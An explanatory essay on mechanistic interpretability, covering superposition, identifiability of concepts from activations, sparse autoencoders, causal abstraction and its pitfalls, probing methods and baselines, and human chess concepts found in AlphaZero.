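# Finding patterns inside AI models that people can use as abstractions

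## What it means to find an abstraction inside a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers design the training procedure that sets these numbers, but nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network recognises a bird or predicts the next word of a sentence, and in almost all cases nobody knows them. Interpretability researchers try to work out those steps by examining the inside of the network. Most look for things that people already understand, such as grammar or the outline of a dog's head. Some ask the more ambitious question of whether a network has learned useful ideas that people do not yet have, and whether people could learn to think with them.

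Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, it probably represents something about the world that people do not know. Superhuman performance is therefore a reason to look for new ideas inside a model, but it does not guarantee that there are any to find. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of such performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A chess program that wins only because it examines more positions per second may contain no ideas worth learning.

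Microscope AI is the plan of learning from a network by looking inside it. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen suggested an early version in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), where they wrote that interfaces to the representations inside a model could give people new tools for reasoning. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post reporting the opinions of a leading interpretability researcher, describes the procedure. People train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it learned, and act on the findings. The post contrasts this with Google Translate, whose ordinary users want translations, while a microscope user would want access to the linguistic knowledge that makes them possible.

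Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, which act in the world directly. He thought better image classifiers had clearer internal concepts than weaker ones, and he expected this trend to continue up to roughly human-level performance. He guessed that beyond that level the concepts would stay crisp but become alien, and if he was right, the most valuable concepts are also among the hardest to understand.

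### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes a list of numbers for each token, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

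Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. Both parts add their output to the running vector and leave the rest of it in place. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

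$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, and the other terms are the outputs of the two parts of each layer so far. Because the activation is a sum, an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, and an analyst can split a late activation into the contributions of separate components.

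There is no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to mean one thing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different numbers. Researchers therefore study directions. A direction is a fixed vector *v*, and the dot product *v·h* measures how far an activation *h* points along it.

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction in the space represented gender. This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on an early collection of such analogies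 but under 30% on a larger one.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions. The strong version, which covers every feature, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak version, since a defender can always say it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. They want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset so that it can be disproved.

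### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store three features in it. Suppose the features' directions, *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃*, have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The network stores the features by adding the directions of the active ones. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU.

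| Active features (each at strength 1) | Raw read-outs for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are active, they interfere, and each comes back at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out completely. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs. The network makes errors on those few inputs but can represent one extra feature.

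In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this through ordinary training. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is a triangle, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension. In another experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

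The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large model, with thousands of dimensions, could therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

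### From a pattern to an abstraction

Suppose a network classifies birds from photographs, and a researcher finds a direction in one layer along which some photographs score high and others near zero. So far this is a *pattern*, a statistical regularity in the layer's activations that may be due to the particular photographs used. If the network's answer depends on it, the pattern is a *feature that the model uses*. If the feature is useful for a task and can be passed to another agent, human or machine, it is a *concept*. An *abstraction* is a concept in a form that a person can hold in mind, apply to new cases and reason with.

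The word "feature" has no agreed definition, and papers use "concept" in different senses. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but this would exclude any important chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might discover before anyone understands it. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a description for it. Schut and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a unit of knowledge that is useful, free of irrelevant information and transferable. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to find beaks on birds. The narrower sense suits the question of what people can learn from a model, because a researcher can check whether the transfer happened.

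A pattern must pass four tests to count as an abstraction: the researcher found it reliably, the model uses it, someone can express it, and a person can learn it. A researcher can apply all four tests to a candidate "beak" direction in the bird classifier.

The direction should be **found reliably**, meaning that it turns up again with fresh photographs, and preferably with a second search method or a retrained network. It should also track only beaks, which is hard because beaks come attached to heads. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, a method that only learns to reconstruct activations has no reliable way to separate them. To separate beaks from heads, the researcher needs photographs of birds with the beak hidden under a wing. Sharkey and colleagues mention real image models that relied on a co-occurring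 feature, recognising fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

A network's answer may not depend on a property even if a researcher can read that property from the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and they find that the literature often conflates the two. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

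Interventions come in three common forms. *Ablation* removes the feature. If the classifier then stops telling hawks from pigeons, it needed the feature, at least on those photographs. *Steering* adds the direction to an activation where it was weak. If pigeons now come out as hawks, the direction is enough to produce the effect in that setting. *Patching* copies part of an activation from one run into another. Take a photograph of a hawk and a copy with the beak painted out, and let the score be the network's preference for "hawk" over "pigeon". Say the score is 6 for the original and 1 for the copy. The researcher runs the copy again, this time inserting the beak component from the original run, and the score rises to 5. Zhao's normalised measure divides the recovered part by the whole gap:

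$$\frac{5-1}{6-1} = 0.8$$

The beak component restores 80% of what the paint removed. These results do not prove that the network has only one representation of beaks. A second pathway may compensate after an ablation and hide the loss, and an edited activation may be unlike anything the network produces in normal use. Zhao therefore recommends combining several kinds of intervention, using unrelated edits as controls, and testing on examples that were not used in the search.

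To test whether an abstraction is **expressible**, one person writes a description, here the word "beak", and a second person uses it to predict the direction's score on new photographs. If the predictions fail on claws and thorns, "hard, curved and pointed" would be a better description, and "beak" was only a plausible guess from the highest-scoring pictures.

A concept is **learnable** if someone who lacks it can study the description, or a set of examples, and then do better than before at sorting birds that were not in the lesson. Most adults would not improve, because they already know what a beak is.

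The results need not agree. A layer could record the colour of the sky behind each bird very reliably even though that information has no effect on the classification. People can also sometimes learn a concept without having it described in words. Schut and colleagues used example positions to teach four grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, and found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying.

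### What machines know and people do not

Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities that rest on them, and M is the machine's equivalent. The beak lies in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, an exceptionally strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. M−H can include new connections between old concepts as well as wholly new concepts.

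The beak was an easy case because people could label the photographs. With a thousand pictures marked "beak" or "no beak", a researcher can search for a matching direction and score the result. Nobody can label examples of a concept in M−H, because nobody knows what to mark. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two methods. In one, researchers start from a list of human concepts and look for parts of the network that match, so they cannot find anything missing from the list. In the other, they take the network apart and then work out what the parts do. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Fourier analysis is old mathematics, so even here the surprise was that the network used a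 known idea.

Without labels, three of the four tests get harder. A researcher cannot score a direction against the right answers, and has to check whether repeated searches agree with one another instead. A faithful description may need words that do not exist yet. A teacher cannot use their own understanding to grade the learner's work, and has to rely on the model's choices or on success at the task. Interventions are affected least, because a researcher can still ablate a direction that nobody can name and see what the model stops doing.

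To place a concept in M−H, researchers must also show that it is new, which they didn't have to do for the beak. That requires an estimate of H, which is partly why Schut and colleagues chose chess, a game whose theory people have developed and recorded over a long period. In most sciences, the boundary of human knowledge is much harder to draw.

According to Schut and colleagues, most research has focused on concepts that humans and models share, and Barez and colleagues still describe concepts outside human categories as underexplored. The main tools for finding those concepts are searches that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Such a search always returns something, but whether it could have returned a different dictionary that fits the activations equally well is partly a mathematical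 question.

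## What theory says can be recovered from activations

Suppose a network adds up the directions of all the concepts present in an input, as in the three-feature example. A researcher sees only the sums and wants to work back to the concepts. Each activation is

$$z = Ac$$

where $c$ lists the strength of each concept and the columns of the matrix $A$ are the concepts' directions. The researcher knows $z$ but neither $A$ nor $c$. It is like knowing that two whole numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them: 3 and 4 fit, but so do 2 and 6. (Theorists call the entries of $c$ "concepts" whether or not anyone could learn them.)

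Identifiability means that the data and some stated assumptions determine one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the concepts are listed. Without it, more data and better search methods don't help, because rival answers would fit even an infinite dataset equally well.

### Why a rotation can go unnoticed

Imagine that a bird classifier has two concepts, size ($c_1$) and brightness ($c_2$), each measured from its average. They vary independently across photographs, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1. Let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so

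$$z = Ac = (AR^{-1})(Rc)$$

The right-hand side produces the same activations from new directions, $AR^{-1}$, and new concepts, $Rc$. The new concepts are $(c_1 - c_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is high for large, dull birds, and $(c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is high for large, bright ones.

Requiring the concepts to be independent does not rule out the rotated pair. The covariance matrix of $c$ is the identity matrix $I$, and that of $Rc$ is $RIR^{T} = I$, so the new concepts are also uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent. A scatter plot of size against brightness is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so infinitely many pairs of concepts fit equally well.

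Independence can't identify the original concepts here because both follow a bell curve (Gaussian) distribution. If size and brightness varied evenly between fixed limits, the cloud would be a square, and a 45-degree turn would make it a diamond. A bird at the far tip of the diamond on one axis would have to be near zero on the other, so the rotated concepts would not be independent. Pierre Comon proved more generally in 1994 that if there are no more concepts than dimensions and at most one concept is Gaussian, independence determines all of them except for their order, sign and scale.

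### How sparsity breaks the tie

Comon's result does not cover superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions. Researchers who study superposition usually assume sparsity instead, meaning that only a few concepts are active at a time. Suppose there are two concepts and each input contains just one of them. Every point then lies on one of two axes, so the points form a cross.

| Original concept strengths | Strengths after a 45-degree rotation | Concepts needed, before and after |
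|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 1, 2 |

Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the rotated one needs twice as many active concepts, so a search for the sparsest description finds the original axes. A 90-degree turn would still need only one concept per point, but it only swaps the two concepts and flips a sign. If both concepts were active on every input, the points would lie off the axes, and the original axes would no longer give a sparser description.

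When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions must also satisfy a condition for each activation to have a unique description. The *spark* of $A$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. If every activation uses at most $s$ concepts and the spark is greater than $2s$, no activation has two different descriptions. To see why, suppose $Ac = Ac'$, where $c$ and $c'$ each have at most $s$ non-zero entries. Then $A(c - c') = 0$, and $c - c'$ has at most $2s$ non-zero entries. If $c$ and $c'$ were different, $2s$ or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, contradicting the assumption that the spark is greater than $2s$.

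The triangle of three directions in two dimensions has a spark of 3, because any two of the directions are independent but all three add up to zero. It passes the test for one active feature, since 3 is greater than 2, but fails for two, since 3 is less than 4. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1, and we could tell these cases apart only if negative strengths were ruled out.

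The argument so far shows how to read an activation once the directions are known. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein showed that under the same condition the data also determine the directions, up to order and scale, if they contain a wide enough variety of combinations.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the same idea but lack the guarantee. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the usual SAE set-up requires sparsity and linearity but puts no lower limit on the dictionary's spark. Researchers can check for identifiability after training, but SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different dictionaries.

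### Working out what stays ambiguous

The framework gives a general recipe for such results. A researcher states which distributions the concepts may follow and which processes may turn concepts into activations, then lists the transformations of the concepts that each assumption permits. The data cannot rule out any transformation that appears on both lists.

In the bird example, the process is linear, which permits every invertible linear transformation. Assuming that the concepts are independent and have a variance of 1 narrows these to rotations and reflections. Ruling out Gaussian concepts leaves only reorderings and changes of sign. The recipe shows which transformations each assumption rules out, and therefore what a researcher loses by dropping it.

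Squires and Ravikumar extend the recipe to noisy processes, which can introduce another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an activation takes the value *u* half the time and *v* half the time. Two equally common concepts might each produce one of the values. Or one concept, present three quarters of the time, could produce *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while a second concept, present the remaining quarter, always produces *v*. Both accounts predict the same even split. Their theorem avoids this ambiguity by requiring all the permitted processes to share one noise mechanism, which acts after a step that loses no information.

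These guarantees assume that data is unlimited and that one of the permitted descriptions is exactly right. Squires and Ravikumar list the case where none is exactly right as an open problem. Real networks probably fall into this case, so the theorems are more useful for showing when a search must fail than for certifying that one has succeeded.

### Atomic features and their predictions

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that a model builds its representation of every text from a fixed set of $M$ directions, using at most $K$ for each text, and that the directions overlap little enough for their strengths to be recoverable. They call the corresponding features atomic.

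If the texts contain a rich enough range of combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ entries per text. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries in total needs at least $2K$ entries for some texts. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but this one allows both to vary.

The paper's example of the pressure towards atoms is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until they have to describe a tree standing alone. Then they need another word meaning "no sidewalk", so they have saved nothing compared with having the words "tree" and "sidewalk".

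Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, and any trained dictionary is probably too small to hold them all. Peng and colleagues proved a "recovery principle" for this case. An atom is recovered if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. The theorem needs suitable sparsity and data in which each atom sometimes appears without each of the others, so it doesn't cover beaks that always appear with heads. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered, although far more were recovered in simulations.

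The principle leads to falsifiable predictions. Peng and colleagues tested them using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

- **Features should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
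- **Large dictionaries should hold both broad and narrow features.** In the smallest dictionary for one model, a feature for words starting with "a" caught 96% of the "ab" words. In a dictionary of 2,048 entries it caught only 24%, because narrower features had taken over. In the largest it caught 95%, alongside a separate "ab" feature.

The drop in the middle disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries per text as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active entries may have caused it.

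These results are evidence for stable features, but the matching was loose. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity reached 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close, so chance does not explain the matches, but two matched directions could still track different things. Persistence could also come from the SAE training method that all the dictionaries share. The paper calls testing the residual streams of models that write text a natural next step, but does not report such a test.

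### When an algorithm summarises a network

Even a correct list of features would not show what the network does with them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful summary of a complicated system. Its central requirement is that translating and running can happen in either order:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. If the algorithm is a good summary, running the altered network and translating the result gives the same values as running the altered algorithm.

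*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because the items match in both pairs, and "no" if one of the faces is frowning, because then only the diamonds match. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

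To test a network against this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on the "no" example and replaces the activations thought to store $B_2$ with those from a run where the second pair matched. In the algorithm, changing $B_2$ to "match" changes the answer to "yes", so the network's answer should change too. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

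In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, with items coded as 0 or 1, two neurons store $B_1$. One computes max(0, $x_1 - x_2$) and the other max(0, $x_2 - x_1$), so they are equal exactly when the items match. In a trained network, researchers found no group of neurons that stored the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts. This gives researchers a reason to prefer one rotation to another, which they lack with the round Gaussian cloud, but the reason comes from the algorithm they are testing.

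Superposition complicates causal abstraction because three features that overlap in two dimensions can't be set to arbitrary values. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) loosens the definition to allow for this and treats training an SAE as a search for a suitable translation.

### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

The definition does not limit the translation to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any invertible map, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps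 in order.

The result holds because each input produces a distinct activation. A complicated enough map can therefore act as a look-up table and do the computation credited to the network. It can sort activations by the value the algorithm would have computed, then send each combination created by a swap to an activation that makes the network output the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can be learned. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order. Flexible non-linear maps matched this algorithm to language models with 100% accuracy, even to untrained models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only after about 3,000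 training steps, but a flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and followed the model's ability more closely.

Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not use. The paper identifies no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow between these extremes.

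Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network with a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and affects nothing. Its value $g$ is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another direction controls the verb, and its value $n$ is −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so $n = -1$ for each.

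A researcher can describe the activation by $g$ and $n - g$ instead of $g$ and $n$, which is an invertible linear change of coordinates. For "man", these coordinates are −1 and 0. If the researcher replaces $g$ with its value from "woman", +1, and holds $n - g$ at 0, then $n$ becomes +1 and the network writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because of the choice of coordinates.

The team found such a "parasite feature" in a real language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. This one is easy to dismiss because English verbs do not work this way. The team also found one for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as predicted. For example, the answer to 27 + 64 went from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition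 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Even if other parts of the model compensated for some of the loss, a successful swap is weak evidence by itself. The patching score of 0.8 in the beak example would call for the same caution if the researcher had searched for the component with the best score.

### Explanations that reach new cases

Long before neural networks were common, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues discuss the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of that argument and accept much of it. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives a researcher reliable control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every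 such match is explanatory.

People usually want an explanation to cover new cases as well as the ones they have already seen. Suppose a child succeeds at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and a psychologist concludes that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. The child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, the psychologist credited the child with too general an ability. Geiger and colleagues likewise want explanations of networks to help people predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs and, ideally, after further training. A map that works as a look-up table can't help predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs, because it has no entries for them.

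An experiment in the 2025 paper supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the maps no longer matched the algorithm to the network. The same maps had passed on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. The test cases have to differ from the training data in a way that matters to the proposed algorithm.

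The reply does not fully resolve the dilemma, because it gives no general rule for choosing the maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the system and the task. Their standard is still useful for concepts that people lack, since a researcher can check predictions about new inputs without naming the variable.

### Unique variables without meanings

None of these results guarantees that a person will understand what a search recovers. The uniqueness theorems identify concepts up to order and scale, so even a perfect search returns an unlabeled list of directions and strengths. A uniquely identified direction might track something simple, such as beaks, or it might depend on hundreds of conditions, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

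Causal abstraction has the same gap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit (a part of a network that does some job) is an interpretation of itself. Such an interpretation is perfectly faithful but of little use, because it is as complicated as the circuit it explains.

Peng and colleagues hypothesize that if people and models both describe the world with sparse combinations of concepts, similar pressures may push them towards the same concepts. This would explain why so many SAE features make sense to people, but their theorems do not prove the hypothesis. If it is true, searching for machine-only concepts would be less rewarding, since the features that are easiest to understand would tend to be concepts people already have.

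## Probing for concepts people already have

Labels remove much of the ambiguity that makes unlabelled searches hard. To look for beaks in the bird classifier, a researcher runs the labelled photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

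$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{c}$ is the predicted label and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the probe also converts the sum into a probability. The weights form a direction in activation space, so a probe that predicts the labels well gives the researcher a candidate "beak" direction.

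Researchers score a probe on examples that it did not see in training. For yes-or-no labels they can count the correct answers. For quantities, such as the length of a beak, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the true value and $\bar{c}$ is the average. Say three beaks measure 1, 2 and 3 cm and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average every time would give 2, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

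### What a good score can hide

Like a flexible map in causal abstraction, a flexible probe can itself compute a concept that the network has not computed. It could learn to recognise beaks from activations that hold little more than the raw pixels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. In a control task for a language model, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label, which a probe can only memorise. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, memorising could explain most of its success. The probe's *selectivity* is the difference between the two scores, here 5 points.

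*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied this measure to a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a board game won by connecting opposite sides of the board. The study also built test boards where a player could win by using a particular concept. The probes and the boards gave consistent results, but the study did not check whether failing to recognise a concept caused the network to misplay it.

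Even a simple probe can score well because the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that a simple description of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. No probe can beat the true ceiling, since the network computes its activations from the input and cannot add information to it. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

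$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for how much a gene's activity truly varies from cell to cell. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A predictor that used only how thoroughly the cells had been sequenced reached 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The probes closed similar shares of the gap this predictor left, 57% and 52%.

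The ceiling can also change with the test data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The probe's $R^2$ for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the ceiling that the probe recovered barely changed, from 78% to 82%, so the lower $R^2$ does not show that the representation degraded.

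Several well-known results look different when compared with such a baseline. Researchers had reported that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. For places around the world, a predictor that saw only short runs of letters from the names reached an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the published probes explained much of the remaining variance. For places in New York City, the letters alone reached 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. The New York scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city, because the names often contain boroughs and street numbers that give away the location.

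In a harder test, probes trained to tell true from false comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a text-only predictor did no better than chance. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored between 92% and 98%. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents them.

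A probe that beats its baseline and its control task shows only that the information is present in the model. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as steering along the probe's direction.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether it had developed concepts that chess players would recognise. They studied only its neural network, which estimates the likely result from a position and suggests moves, and not the search that AlphaZero uses to look ahead.

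The team defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The concept "bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square and 0 otherwise. Code could therefore supply all the labels. Some of this code came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for judging things like king safety and mobility. The team programmed another 116 concepts, such as forks and pins.

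The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human chess. For each concept, the team trained probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on separate positions (30,000 for numerical concepts). A penalty on the size of the probe's weights pushed most of them to zero, which limited the probe's ability to compute the concept itself. The team repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in its million steps of training. The results show which concepts the network represents, where in the network they are represented and when in training they appear.

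This design has two built-in controls. Probing the input shows what is readable before the network processes it, and probing the untrained network shows what is readable with random weights. As a third control, probes were trained on random labels, and they scored zero everywhere.

For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, they rose quickly over the network's first ten or so blocks and then levelled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the study, reports that probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position reached an $R^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. A second training run showed similar patterns.

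Some concepts followed a different pattern. Scores for whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept rising through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. Scores for Stockfish's measure of threats peaked in early blocks and then fell sharply. The network may compute threats as an intermediate step and then discard them, or it may store them later in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Several concepts about pawns were hard to read anywhere in the network.

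The probes' mistakes also revealed a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the work between evaluating a position and searching ahead. In 12 test positions, the probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations gave a score far more favourable to White than Stockfish's own. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's score does not need to account for such captures, because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

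The team tested how the concepts related to AlphaZero's evaluation by using their values to predict the network's estimate of the game's result. After 128,000 training steps, the weights on the pieces were close to the values beginners learn. The number and value of the pieces mattered first, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only after about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games played between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated pieces crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

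AlphaZero's play developed differently from human play as it learned these concepts. It began by giving all opening moves roughly equal weight and gradually narrowed its choices. Recorded human play started with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and became more varied over five centuries. Separate training runs also settled on different openings. In one well-known position, one run gave 93% of its weight to a reply that another run gave 5.5%.

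The team also searched without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. For each of the network's 20 blocks, this method rebuilds the 256 numbers for each square as a sum of 36 shared patterns, or factors, with no negative weights, giving 720 factors in total. One factor in an early block tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and another counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a square. Most of the factors in later blocks remained unexplained. This result and the levelling-off after the tenth block suggest that the list of human concepts mainly covers what the earlier part of the network does.

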